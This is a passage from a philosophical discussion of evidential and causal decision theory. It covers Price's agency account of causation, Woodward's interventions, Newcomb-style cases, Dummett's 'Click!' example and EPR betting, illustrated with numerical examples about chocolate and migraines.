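The definition implies, without needing an experimenter, that a Berlin childhood causes a craving for doughnuts and not the reverse. Anything correlated with a Berlin childhood, such as having parents who worked there, should also be correlated with the craving. But skipping breakfast may be correlated with the craving without being correlated with where someone grew up.

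It can also distinguish the two chocolate worlds. Suppose that on some days a canteen serves chocolate cake, which raises the share of people who eat chocolate from 38 to 60 per cent. If S is a common cause, the migraine rate stays at 0.34 on those days. Cake days are then correlated with eating chocolate but not with migraine, so chocolate doesn't cause migraine. If chocolate triggers S, the rate rises to about 0.43. These figures differ whether or not anyone deliberates, so an observer that can't act could work out from the canteen's records which world it was in.

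The definition assumes that the world always contains enough further correlations to settle the matter. Papineau now thinks theories of this kind, including his own earlier one, are wrong because some correlations have no causal explanation. Water levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, but neither causes the other and they need not have a common cause. Selection also creates correlations, as it did among the mothers of underweight babies. Similarly, among people with the same high blood pressure, those who are less anxious will tend to weigh more. Papineau also cites certain correlations between distant particles in quantum physics.

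He still aims to explain causation without agents, but he now identifies it with structures of laws rather than with correlations. In these structures, each quantity depends on others and on outside influences that are independent of one another. Correlations are then a usual sign of causal structure, but they can sometimes mislead. On this view, the arrangement of the laws explains why a Berlin childhood remains correlated with the craving when the childhood is under an agent's control. Price would instead explain the causal link by the fact that this correlation remains.

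If Papineau is right, the evidentialist loses Price's account of what causes are, but she can accept the doctors' causal claims as claims about laws. Scientists can often test such claims from ordinary statistics, and she doesn't need an idealised agent to interpret them. She would still need CP, or something like it, to get from those claims to her credences. The canteen's records could convince her that chocolate is harmless, but she couldn't learn from them whether her own decision to eat it, on a day with no cake, is a sign that she has S.

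## Whether the idea of a free act already presupposes causation

On Price's account, a cause stays correlated with its effect when an agent freely controls the cause. The account is circular if we can't say what free control is without mentioning causes. This objection could be about meaning, since "bringing about" sounds like another phrase for causing. It could be about freedom, since we may need causal terms to say which acts count as free. Or it could be about knowledge, since an agent may need causal beliefs to tell which correlations will survive her choice.

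Menzies and Price wanted a reductive analysis of causation, one that explains it entirely in other terms. An evidentialist wants a good decision rule that an agent can follow without thinking about causes. Either project could succeed even if the other fails.

### Learning what "bringing about" means

Menzies and Price counted one event as a cause of another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They answered the objection about meaning by saying that we learn "bringing about" from examples, not from a definition. A child learns what it is to look red by seeing red things and noticing that they are alike, without needing any other colour word first. Similarly, they said, from an early age we all have "direct personal experience of doing one thing and thence achieving another".

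They also described these examples without using the word "cause". A person acts, something she wanted follows, and she believed that her act made it more probable.

Woodward objects that nobody gets the concept of a cause purely from experience, because much of what we learn consists of practical skills and depends on how our brains work. Price answers that he and Menzies meant "experience" as in "teaching experience", which people get by teaching rather than by watching lessons.

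This answers Woodward, but Menzies and Price's description of the examples still fits cases in which the act doesn't produce the result. Suppose that S comes and goes, and that the migraine sufferer's diary for 1,000 days matches the original population table. She abstained from chocolate on 620 days and had no migraine on 510 of them. Suppose too that whenever she abstained, she wanted to avoid a migraine and believed that abstaining made one less likely. All 510 days then fit the description, but if S is a common cause, abstaining didn't prevent any migraines. The description fits switching on a lamp equally well, and there the act does produce the result.

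Learners of colour words have a similar problem, because they see some things in bad light. Price uses an example from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which John, who works in a tie shop, learns to correct his colour judgements for unusual lighting. The sufferer could correct her judgement too. Suppose she gives up chocolate for a year, whatever her cravings. Going by the diary's rate for days without chocolate, she would expect about 65 migraines, but she would have about 124 if S is a common cause. Disappointments like this could teach her that some acts only accompany the results she wants.

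Someone can therefore learn to distinguish causation from mere sequence by acting, if she acts in varied enough ways and notices when she fails. In a passage that Price quotes, Woodward suggests that people treat their own voluntary acts as interventions by default, without having the concept of an intervention. This default often works. When a visitor flips an unfamiliar switch and a light comes on, or a baby kicks a leg that a string connects to a mobile, a hidden state is unlikely to have produced both the movement and the result. The default misleads the sufferer because S does produce both her cravings and her migraines.

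A learner also has to discover that the connections she uses exist when other people act and when nobody does. Woodward distinguishes creatures that know only what follows from their own acts from those that have made one or both of these discoveries. Price agrees that the distinction matters, and says a full defence of the joint paper would have to compare these discoveries with the way people come to treat colours as objective.

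Price now prefers to give up the reductive analysis. He accepts that "agents" would be a circular answer to the question of what a world must contain for there to be causes, because agency is itself a kind of causation. He asks instead how people came to think and talk about causes. Our ancestors had to be agents for this to happen, but they didn't need to think of themselves that way. A theorist can therefore describe what they did in causal terms without assuming that they already had causal concepts.

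If the objection about meaning is sound, it defeats only the reductive analysis. The evidential rule needs credences in outcomes given acts, and a person can have these without being able to define "bring about". An evidentialist could therefore keep her rule even though she would have to give up Price's explanation of what causes are.

### Which free acts break a correlation?

An agent probability depends on the supposition that the agent acts freely. Some philosophers think an act is free if it is voluntary and nobody forces it, and others think it is free only if nothing determines it. In his article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward argues that neither kind of freedom is enough to remove spurious correlations. An experimenter could check the air pressure and then freely set a barometer's needle to match. The needle would still predict storms without causing them, even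 if nothing determined the experimenter's choice.

We could also require that a free act not be correlated with other causes in the situation, as Price's 1991 paper seems to suggest. Woodward replies that this has little to do with what people usually mean by freedom, and that it still isn't enough. His example is a drug with a placebo effect. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin for each of 200 migraine patients and gives a pill to those who get heads. The drug in the pill does nothing, but people who take a pill expect to feel better, which helps them recover. Of the 100 patients who take it, 60 recover, compared with 40 of the 100 who don't. The doctor acted freely and at random, yet taking the drug is correlated with recovery.

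Woodward therefore replaces free acts with interventions, which he defines by their causes and effects. For an event I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y, it must meet four conditions:

- I alone determines X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- I doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie on a path from I through X to Y.

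In the pill trial, X is whether a patient takes the drug, Y is whether she recovers, and I is whether the doctor gives her the pill. Getting the pill makes her expect to recover. That expectation helps her recover independently of the drug, so I does not meet the second condition. The doctor can fix this by giving the other patients an identical pill without the drug. Then 60 out of 100 recover in each group, and taking the drug is no longer correlated with recovery.

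A broken second condition need not matter to someone deciding what to do. If the doctor wants patients to recover, giving them the pill is a good idea, because the pill works even though the drug in it doesn't. The chocolate case is different because it breaks the third condition. If S gives the sufferer a craving that leads her to choose chocolate, then S causes her decision and also causes her migraine by a route that bypasses the chocolate. Her decision is therefore evidence about S, even if it is entirely voluntary.

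This suggests that the independence claim needs acts that are free from the influence of causes like S. Woodward accepts that his conditions are causal and doesn't offer a reductive analysis. He argues that they are still informative, because we can apply them to X and Y without already knowing whether X causes Y. A researcher testing whether chocolate causes migraine needs to know that the coin has no link with S, but doesn't need to know what effects chocolate has. If we always had to know whether X causes Y before applying the conditions, we could never learn about causes from experiments.

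Strandin is less optimistic. He argues that the main fault in the older agency theories is that their conditions are too weak to guarantee causation, and that strengthening the conditions makes the theories viciously circular. He thinks Woodward's definition is viciously circular too. But he keeps part of Woodward's theory as a useful guide to inferring causes from the results of interventions, even if it doesn't explain what causes are.

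An evidentialist could look for a definition of freedom that doesn't mention causes. In Fernandes's model of deliberation, an agent's beliefs must not settle how she will decide, but her decision must settle what she will do. The sufferer can meet both requirements while having a credence of 0.38 that she will eat and a higher credence in S if she eats than if she abstains. This kind of freedom is therefore too weak to support the independence claim.

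She could instead call an act free only if it is probabilistically independent of everything that came before it. This condition uses only time and probability, and it makes Ramsey's remark true of free acts by definition. But she would then need a reason to think her own choice is free in this sense, and the population figures suggest that choices about chocolate usually aren't.

If the objection about freedom is sound, it defeats a reductive analysis of causation based on free acts. It doesn't by itself show that an evidentialist needs causal beliefs, because a person's choice might meet Woodward's conditions without her having checked them, just as the visitor's flip of the switch does. The objection threatens the evidential theory only if she has to know that the conditions hold before she can set her credences.

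### Price's answer to Woodward

Woodward counts it as an advantage that his conditions don't mention people. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he wrote that in his theory "there is nothing logically special about human action or agency". In an answer published in 2017, Price accepts that free acts don't always count as interventions. He treats this as another case in which people learn to correct their first judgements, as John does in the tie shop. But he denies that we can specify what an intervention is independently of an agent's point of view.

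All four conditions distinguish causes from effects, so they assume that causation has a direction. Price compares this direction to the difference between locals and foreigners. Foreigners are real, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking, since people on each side of a border rightly call those on the other side foreigners. Price thinks that agents whose time ran in the opposite direction to ours would likewise be right to call our effects causes. They would also disagree with us about which events were interventions.

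He gives another example to show that this could affect what we say about distant places. In it, two wormholes (tunnels through space-time) connect a remote region to ours. If we send one of a pair of matching clocks through each wormhole, the clocks arrive running in opposite directions in time. Which things in that region we could change by changing others would depend on which wormhole we used. Price argues that anyone who thinks causation there has a direction independent of any agent has no way to find out what it is.

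Price also finds a milder dependence on viewpoint in ordinary causal judgements. Suppose a patient dies because nobody gave her antibiotics. We don't blame her death on a stranger in a distant city, though she would have lived if he had visited and brought some. Woodward's explanation is that we don't treat the visit as a serious possibility, and he accepts that this makes causal claims slightly subjective. Price says we treat the stranger's behaviour as fixed rather than open to choice. A critic could reply that the stranger's absence was also a cause, but one we have no reason to mention.

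The argument about direction is more important, but it depends on the claim that only agents could determine which way causation runs. Papineau rejects this claim because he thinks the structure of laws and independent outside influences can determine the direction.

Van Aken (2018), in *Causal Interactionism*, argues that Woodward and Price are both slightly mistaken. He distinguishes overt agency, such as deliberate bodily movement, from mental agency, such as deliberate reasoning, and argues that Woodward's theory relies only on mental agency. That would concede less than Price wants. If Woodward's theory needs agents only to reason about imagined interventions, it doesn't follow that the direction of causation depends on when agents deliberate.

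Even if Price is right about direction, this doesn't solve the sufferer's problem. She already knows that S comes before the chocolate. She needs to know whether S is influencing her decision, and she can't learn this from the fact that she deliberates before she acts.

### What someone can learn from frequencies

Suppose a newcomer has the original table for S, chocolate and migraine, but no idea what causes what. She can apply the evidential rule without any causal beliefs, and by that rule she should abstain. But she can't tell whether chocolate triggers S, so she doesn't know whether abstaining would help her.

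The problem isn't limited to tables. Woodward's encyclopedia article gives a general example using equations, which we can fill in with numbers:

Y = 2X + U
Z = X + 3Y + V

Here U and V stand for outside influences. If we substitute the first equation into the second, we get

Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V.

The first equation and the new one together describe the same observations as the original pair. But if we read the equations causally, the two pairs give different answers about what would happen if someone raised Y by 1 and left X alone. Z would rise by 3 under the original pair but wouldn't change under the new pair.

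The newcomer might still use the data to rule out the new pair as a description of the causes. W contains U, so the outside influences on Y and Z in the new pair are correlated, whereas Papineau's account requires them to be independent. This doesn't help in the chocolate case, because the outside influences there can be independent whether S is a common cause or chocolate triggers S.

Dates would help the newcomer more. Suppose the table records that everyone took a blood test for S before deciding whether to eat. If she accepts Ramsey's remark, her credence in a migraine is 0.34 whichever option she considers, so she eats. Causal decision theory recommends the same choice, but she reached it using only dates, frequencies and Ramsey's remark.

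This works only because the table includes S. If it recorded only chocolate and migraine, she would see that people who eat chocolate are more likely to have a migraine later. Ramsey's remark doesn't justify ignoring a correlation with a later event. To explain the correlation away, she would have to suspect that some earlier state caused both. Even with S in the table, she needs a reason to apply Ramsey's remark to herself when the records show that people with S eat chocolate more often.

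### Adding records of deliberate choices

Now give her the records of 1,000 people who thought carefully about whether to eat chocolate. Of these, 400 ate it and 600 abstained. The expected number of migraines depends on what was going on:

| Situation | Migraines among the 400 who ate | Migraines among the 600 who abstained |
|---|---|---|
| S is a common cause but didn't influence these choices | 136 | 204 |
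| S is a common cause and influenced these choices, as in the uneven survey result | 232 | 108 |
| Chocolate triggers S | 242 | 106 |

If the records show 136 and 204 migraines, the rate is 34 per cent in both groups. The newcomer can reasonably use this figure for herself, as long as she has no reason to think she differs from the people in the records. She then has the same credence in a migraine for both options, so she eats the chocolate under the evidential rule without needing a causal belief.

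If the records show about 232 and 108, or about 242 and 106, she learns that careful thought didn't remove the correlation, but not why, because chance could easily account for the difference between the two pairs. Under the evidential rule she should abstain in both situations, but under the causal rule she should abstain only if chocolate triggers S.

Equal rates could also mislead her about what chocolate does. Suppose that chocolate raises everyone's risk of a migraine by 20 percentage points, but that the people who chose to eat it would have had a risk of 14 per cent without it, compared with 34 per cent for those who abstained. Both groups would then have a migraine rate of 34 per cent. If she used that rate for both options, the evidential rule would favour eating by 1, the value of the chocolate. But raising the risk of a migraine, which is worth −10, by 0.2 lowers the expected value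 of eating by 2, so the causal rule would favour abstaining by 1. The records are enough for her to apply the evidential rule, but not to ensure that it agrees with the causal rule.

She would learn more from a trial that assigned chocolate by coin toss. She wouldn't necessarily need a causal belief to trust it. She might know only that coin tosses have been uncorrelated with everything anyone has compared them with. She could also check whether S was equally common in both groups.

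Suppose the trial gives a migraine rate of 34 per cent for both options, while the records of deliberate choices give 58 per cent for eaters and 18 per cent for abstainers. The records seem to fit her better, because she is also choosing deliberately. The obvious reason to use the trial's figures instead is the causal belief that S, not the chocolate, explains the difference among the people in the records.

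An evidentialist who accepts CP, Price's principle that causal beliefs should guide credences, can let the agent use her causal belief. But someone has to form that belief first, and an adviser with only the same figures would also have to choose whether to rely on the trial or the records.

The objection about knowledge is therefore the one that could defeat the claim that evidential theory can do without causal notions. It succeeds if an agent needs causal beliefs to justify using the trial's figures, because without those beliefs she couldn't rely on the evidential rule to give the causal theory's advice. An evidentialist could still avoid causal notions by using the figures for people who chose, and abstaining from chocolate. But she would then have to admit that the correlation between chocolate and migraine doesn't disappear from the viewpoint of the person choosing.

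## Cases in which the two theories still disagree

An evidentialist may hope that the link between chocolate and migraine disappears when the sufferer considers her own choice. In Newcomb's problem, the link between choice and prediction remains when the agent considers her own choice, if we stipulate that the predictor is reliable about everyone, however they choose. Price accepts this for a seer whose forecasts come true even when a computer picks the boxes, and in that case recommends taking only the opaque box.

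The causal rule seems to favour taking both boxes, because the seer has already decided whether to put the million in the box. But under EviCausalism, the contents of the box depend causally on the agent's choice, so the causal rule favours taking only one box too. Price holds that if we keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", the case is an exception to the causal rule.

Nozick had already discussed versions of Newcomb's problem in which the choice affects the forecast, where the causal rule clearly favours taking one box. Price adds a claim about what causation is. If he is right, once we agree that the agent's choice is evidence for her about what is in the box, we can't treat whether it affects the contents as a separate question.

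### Crystal balls and fair coins

Price supports this with an analogy to chance. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, credences should normally match known chances. But suppose a reliable crystal ball shows someone that a fair coin will land tails. Lewis thought she should trust the ball, and he allowed exceptions to his principle for such evidence. Hall preferred to keep the principle without exceptions and say that, given the ball, the chance of heads is no longer 0.5. Lewis and Hall agreed on how she should bet and disagreed about what to call the chance.

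Price then describes a betting game that he calls Chewcomb, short for "chancy Newcomb problem". God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. But Satan, also truthfully, tells her that when she bets on the coin, it lands tails about 99 per cent of the time. If she uses this information, betting on heads is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1 and betting on tails is worth 0.99 × $50 = $49.50. Lewis's policy on crystal balls suggests that she should bet on tails.

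Now Price lets her decline to bet, in which case the coin lands tails half the time. This makes Satan's information conditional on something she does, and Lewis insisted that the causal rule must use plain credences, not credences conditional on acts. Price takes her plain credence in heads to be 0.5, so the causal rule favours heads. Lewis then has three unattractive options. If he recommends heads in both versions of the game, he ignores the crystal ball. If he recommends tails in both, he breaks the causal rule. If he recommends tails in the first version and heads in the second, his advice changes only because the agent may now refuse a free bet, an option no sensible person would take.

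Lewis knew such cases were difficult. He set aside agents who foresee the results of chance processes, and said he had no firm views about them. Price regards this as withdrawing from the debate.

Lewis may have had an easier answer, however. If b is the agent's credence that she will bet, her plain credence in heads is

P(heads) = 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 − 0.49b.

Since the bet is free, b should be close to 1. If it is 0.99, her credence in heads is about 0.015, and the causal rule favours tails by nearly $48. It favours tails whenever b is above about 0.34. Price can block this answer by denying that she has a credence in her own act while deliberating, but causalists need not accept that view.

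Another version of the game avoids this problem. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. The agent can take only the opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Satan says that the coin lands tails in 99 per cent of cases in which people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99 per cent of cases in which they take both. As in Newcomb's problem, the evidential value is $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both. Under the causal rule, taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the agent's credence in heads.

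A causalist can't say here that the money is already in the box, because nobody has tossed the coin yet. She has to say that the agent can't influence a fair coin. Price replies that if we follow Hall, the chance of tails is higher given that the agent takes one box. The agent then raises the chance of tails by taking one box, and we ordinarily count raising the chance of something as influencing it.

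But the analogy with the crystal ball is weaker than Price needs. If someone ignores the ball, bets on heads and loses, she would have won by betting on tails, so causalists can criticise her in the usual way. If someone takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, then on the ordinary understanding of what would have happened, she would have done $1,000 worse by taking one. Price recognises this difference, so he goes on to challenge that understanding. The coin games alone don't show that causalists have to give it up. Gallow argues more generally, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, that foreknowledge creates no new problems for causal decision theory, because some of the supposed problems aren't problems, some are old ones in a new form, and some belong to theories about how to suppose that things had gone differently.

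### Dummett's "Click!"

In 1954, Michael Dummett gave an example of someone acting to affect the past. He imagined finding that an envelope never contained a bill if he said "Click!" before opening it. In the example, he keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to go on saying "Click!". He would be preventing anyone from having sent a bill the day before, rather than turning a bill into a letter from a friend.

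Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, turn this into a Newcomb problem by making him pay two pence each time he says "Click!" Suppose that half his envelopes contain a bill when he keeps quiet, and that the average bill is £1 (240 pence in 1954). Keeping quiet then costs him an average of 120 pence per envelope, and saying "Click!" costs him two. But each envelope either contains a bill or doesn't before he speaks. If speaking can't change that, he would save two pence every time by keeping quiet.

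In 1954 Dummett called the connection "quasi-causation", because he thought a genuine cause had to start a process leading to its effect. By 1964 he was willing to call it backwards causation, but he hadn't changed his mind about whether it could be rational to act on such a connection.

Price and Liu use the example to pose a dilemma for a causalist who would keep her tuppence. They ask how she knows that saying "Click!" doesn't affect the post. If she answers that causes never come after their effects, she has to explain why a rational agent should respect that rule when ignoring it would save him money on envelope after envelope. If she instead defines causes as whatever it is rational to use as means to an end, she has to know whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can say whether it is a cause. In that case, causal decision theory can't settle the dispute.

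She might appeal instead to what would have happened if he had kept quiet. Price and Liu answer with another of Dummett's examples. Smith and Jones are each offered two boxes, and a psychologist has put either £10 or £1,000 in each, depending on how many he predicted they would open. Smith opens both and gets £20. He says that if he had opened only one, he would have got £10. Jones replies that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each. Dummett thought Smith's claim probably fitted ordinary usage better, but that this didn't make Smith's choice rational. Price and Liu think Dummett conceded too much. If Jones is right about what would have happened, Smith should have opened only one box even by the causalist's standard.

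They compare the possible positions on causation with those on chance:

| Position | Chance and crystal balls | Causation and Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| The rule always holds, but the chances or causes are unusual | Hall | EviCausalism, and Dummett in 1964 |
| The chances or causes are ordinary, but the rule has exceptions | Lewis | Dummett in 1954 |
| The chances or causes are ordinary, and the rule always holds | Nobody they know of | Two-boxers, including Lewis |

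The "Click!" example supports Price and Liu best if Dummett tests the connection properly. Suppose he tosses a coin to decide when to say the word, and for years no bill arrives on the days he says it. Many people would then conclude that the word somehow affects the post. A causalist could agree and pay the tuppence without giving up her rule. But to defend taking both of the seer's boxes in Newcomb's problem, she has to explain why similar evidence shouldn't change her mind there.

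### What the one-boxer could have had

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually end up much richer than people who take both. Evidentialists therefore often ask causalists, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis answered that taking the thousand doesn't affect whether a person gets the million, so anyone who takes it ends up with a thousand more than he would otherwise have had. Joyce adds that a one-boxer who wins the million must believe that she would have won it whatever she did, so on this view her choice cost her $1,000.

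Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, gives a parallel example in which the observer judges people's eye color instead of forecasting their choices. He puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that their eyes are blue, and otherwise leaves it empty. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue usually makes $1,000,000 and Green usually makes $1,000, but nobody would conclude that Blue chooses better, because Blue has better opportunities and wastes $1,000 each time by leaving the other box.

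Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans people's brains for a property, E, that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. People with E are then richer because the predictor gives them the chance to win a million, just as the observer favours people with blue eyes.

This explains why comparing bank balances isn't enough, but it doesn't refute Price. As Wells points out, people know their own eye colour, so even an evidentialist would take both boxes in the first example. But if an agent doesn't know whether she has E, her choice is evidence about it. And if a computer made the choice at random, a scan for E presumably couldn't predict it, so Price would recommend taking both boxes here too. The seer is a harder case for Wells, because no property of the agent's brain explains the seer's success. A causalist can still say that the people he expects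 to take one box have better opportunities, but it is much less clear that those opportunities are independent of their choices, as Blue's are.

### A fair game that evidentialists lose

Wells also gives an argument from riches against the evidential theory. Suppose first that someone facing Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Even if she follows the evidential rule, she will take both boxes after looking, whatever she sees, so she regards looking as bad news. If the predictor is 90 per cent reliable, she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid it. Wells doesn't base the argument on this case, because evidentialists still end up richer than causalists in it.

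His main example uses a fair coin to give everyone the same opportunities. If the coin lands heads, a box contains a cheque for $6,000, and if it lands tails, the box contains an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can either pay $3,000 for it or have it free, and paying seems absurd.

A reliable predictor then forecasts whether she will pay. He turns on a light if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it free. He turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and he expects her to pay. In the other two cases, he tosses a coin to decide. She may look at the light at no cost before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking. For 800 people, half of whom pay for the box, a perfect predictor would produce these expected counts:

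| | Light on, cheque | Light on, invoice | Light off, cheque | Light off, invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Take it free | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Half the people in each row get the cheque, so paying doesn't help. But when the light is on, everyone who pays gets the cheque, compared with two-thirds of those who don't. Under the evidential rule, paying is therefore worth $3,000 and taking the box free is worth about $2,667. When the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box free about −$4,000. An evidentialist who looks at the light will therefore pay whether it is on or off.

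Before looking, the evidentialist can work out that she would lose an average of $2,000 by paying and gain an average of $1,000 by taking the box free. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box free, for an average loss of $1,000. A causalist takes the box free whether the light is on or off, and gains an average of $1,000. Wells concludes that evidentialists do worse because they choose badly.

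An evidentialist could avoid the loss by committing herself in advance to take the box for free after looking. Some philosophers think a bad result for agents who can't commit themselves doesn't count against a theory. Wells replies that causalists in the same game can't commit themselves either but still do better.

Price has a better reply if the predictor relies on the players' personalities, because a computer's random choices would then be unrelated to the predictor's forecasts. Among players with the same light, the cheque would be equally common whether or not the computer made them pay, so by Price's standard the agent should look and take the box without paying.

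This reply fails if the predictor is a seer, because the counts in the table would then be the same when a computer chose. It also creates a difficulty for EviCausalism, because paying becomes evidence about what is in the box only after the agent looks at the light. Price seems to have to say either that looking at the light lets her influence the result of an earlier coin toss, or that she should follow the evidence even though she has no such influence. The first claim is hard to believe, and if she acts on the second, she ends up $2,000 per game worse off than a causalist.

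### Does "backward causation" only change a word?

Joyce defines a Newcomb problem partly by the agent's belief that her choice won't affect the forecast. So if Price says that the choice does affect it, a causalist can accuse him of discussing a different problem. Price expected this objection, and he agrees that renaming a choice can't make an irrational act rational.

His main answer is that he doesn't need the new name, since causalists may keep the old one if they allow exceptions to their rule. He objects only to keeping the ordinary idea of causation while insisting that the rule always holds. Price and Liu similarly reply that anyone may stipulate that causation works normally in Newcomb's problem, but must still explain why normal causation should guide choice in a case where everyone agrees that one-boxers end up richer.

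Price also cites Terence Horgan's complaint that two-boxers argue in a circle, because they always defend their choice by appealing to what would have happened. But an evidentialist can argue in a circle too. Wells points out that an evidentialist who says people should choose whatever has the highest expected return is only restating the evidential rule.

Price accepts that a realistic medical case would support the charge if the act really was evidence, for the agent, of something it didn't cause. It would be implausible to say that such a case put any strain on our idea of causation. He thinks such cases are hard to find. The uneven result of the chocolate survey would be one, unless the agent has some reason to ignore it.

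Price and Liu's own method doesn't clearly give her a reason. They imagine an evidentialist, Devi, who asks which policy would make people better off over a long series of cases. They say that people who gave up smoking to avoid bad news about a gene would have the gene as often as smokers, so they would gain nothing and Devi would keep smoking. That case corresponds to the even survey result. In the uneven result, however, people who abstain from chocolate to avoid bad news about S have S less often and get fewer migraines. If Devi looked only at who ended up better off, she would have to say that abstaining prevents S. But Price himself says it would be idiotic to claim that people can cause themselves to lack a gene.

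Devi could instead use Price's random-assignment test and eat the chocolate, but she would still need a reason to prefer the figures for people assigned by a coin to the figures for people who chose for themselves. This problem doesn't arise with the seer, because his forecasts are equally accurate for both groups.

### Bets on distant particles

Quantum physics may provide real examples of correlations without causes. Physicists can prepare a pair of entangled particles and send each to a different device. *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations* (Ahmed and Caulton 2014) describes bets on a version in which each device has three settings and displays "yes" or "no". The devices always agree when they are on the same setting, but only 25 per cent of the time when they are on different settings. Each device on its own shows "yes" half the time.

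Devices on different settings agree less than a third of the time on average. This could not happen if each pair of particles carried matching instructions for all three settings and those instructions were unrelated to the choice of settings. There are only two possible answers, so at least two of the three instructions would have to be the same, and devices on different settings would agree at least a third of the time on average.

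Ahmed and Caulton consider eight possible explanations of these results and argue that the evidential and causal theories give different advice under three of them. Under each of these three, there is a real correlation somewhere in the experiment (for example, between the two readings), but it is not causal.

Suppose a bet on two devices with the same setting pays 1 − z if they agree and loses z if they don't, where z is between 0 and 1. Since the devices always agree, the bet is worth 1 − z under the evidential rule. Ahmed and Caulton think a causalist who accepts one of the three explanations can't rule out disagreement, because she must treat the readings as independent. If her credence in agreement is only 0.9 and z is 0.95, she values the bet at −0.05 and turns it down, although it would win her 0.05 every time.

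They claim that giving any credence to one of these explanations is enough to create a problem for causal decision theory, but they concede that the conflict doesn't arise on any version of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics.

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that a causalist should use the chances from quantum physics. The causal rule evaluates an act by what would follow if she performed it, and they think any lawlike connection can help to establish this, whether or not it is causal. They also point out that her choice of bet neither affects the readings nor gives her evidence about them. The causal and evidential rules therefore use the same credences, unlike in Newcomb's problem.

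They add that the conditions Ahmed and Caulton place on the causalist contradict at least two of the explanations she is supposed to accept. Someone who thinks the two readings are linked without a cause shouldn't also treat them as independent. An evidentialist who accepted those conditions would bet against the experimental results too. Ahmed and Caulton suggest that the chances might vary between runs while the overall frequencies do not. But if a limit like the one-third minimum holds for the chances in every run, it must also hold for their average.

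This defends the causalist's bets well, but it makes the causal theory less causal. If she can rely on lawlike connections that aren't causal, she needs a reason not to rely on the connection between her choice and the seer's forecast. Koberinski and colleagues' discussion of the Newcomb problem doesn't provide one, because the predictor in their version is a personality tester. An open box contains $50 and a closed box contains $1,000 or nothing. If the agent thinks the tester is 60 per cent reliable, then under the evidential rule taking only the closed box is worth $600 and taking both is worth $450. Koberinski and colleagues recommend taking both, and so would Price, since a personality test can't predict a random choice. But the seer's success could be the kind of lawlike dependence that they think a causalist should use.

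### Betting on a determined past

*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a pair of bets that doesn't need a predictor. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition, P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suppose P is the proposition that past events have determined that Suzie will take Bet 2, and she is certain that the past determines everything she does. Then she wins $1 if she takes Bet 2, because P is true, and loses $1 if she takes Bet 1, because P is false. But she can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false. The causal rule therefore favours Bet 1, although she is certain that she would lose $1 by taking it.

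This case looks worse for the causal theory than Newcomb's problem, but it also creates a problem for Price's defence of the evidential theory. If Suzie must treat her acts as independent of the past, her credence in P is the same whichever bet she takes, so the evidential rule also favours Bet 1. To recommend Bet 2, Price would have to say that her choice affects the past, or make an exception to Ramsey's remark. An evidentialist who lets Suzie use all her evidence can recommend Bet 2 more easily, but then has no general reason to tell the migraine sufferer to ignore some of her own evidence.

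In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that neither theory handles every case correctly. He thinks Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory, while Arif Ahmed's examples support the evidential theory. He proposes judging an option by how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't affect is as it actually is. This still requires distinguishing what a decision affects from what it doesn't, so his proposal wouldn't make causal notions unnecessary.

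### When it is best to do nothing

Vassend looks for a difference between the theories in more ordinary decisions. A computer works well most of the time but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs and there is no repair shop nearby, so she should leave it alone. Vassend thinks she reaches this conclusion from two claims:

- Leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
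- Trying to fix it will lower that probability.

Suppose the computer works when two of its parts, A and B, are in the same position. Each part has two positions, and B is equally likely to be in either. A normally follows B, matching its position 90 per cent of the time. If the owner forces A into a fixed position, the two will match half the time. Her credence that the computer will work is therefore 0.9 if she leaves A alone and 0.5 if she forces it.

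In evidential terms, Vassend takes the first claim to mean that the agent's overall credence that the computer will work equals her credence given that she leaves it alone. But her overall credence must be an average of her credences given each act, so if she might interfere, it is below 0.9 and the claims can't both be true. Vassend argues that this holds even if she has no credences in her own acts, because her other credences must still be consistent with some assignment of probabilities to those acts. In the causal theory, 0.9 is the probability that the undisturbed computer will work, and interference is a change to that system, so there is no contradiction.

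The proof needs one further condition, that interfering has a probability above zero. If the owner is certain that she will leave the computer alone, both claims can be true. This doesn't help her much if she is still deciding, but she can also reject the first claim. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will interfere, her overall credence that the computer will work is

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.86.

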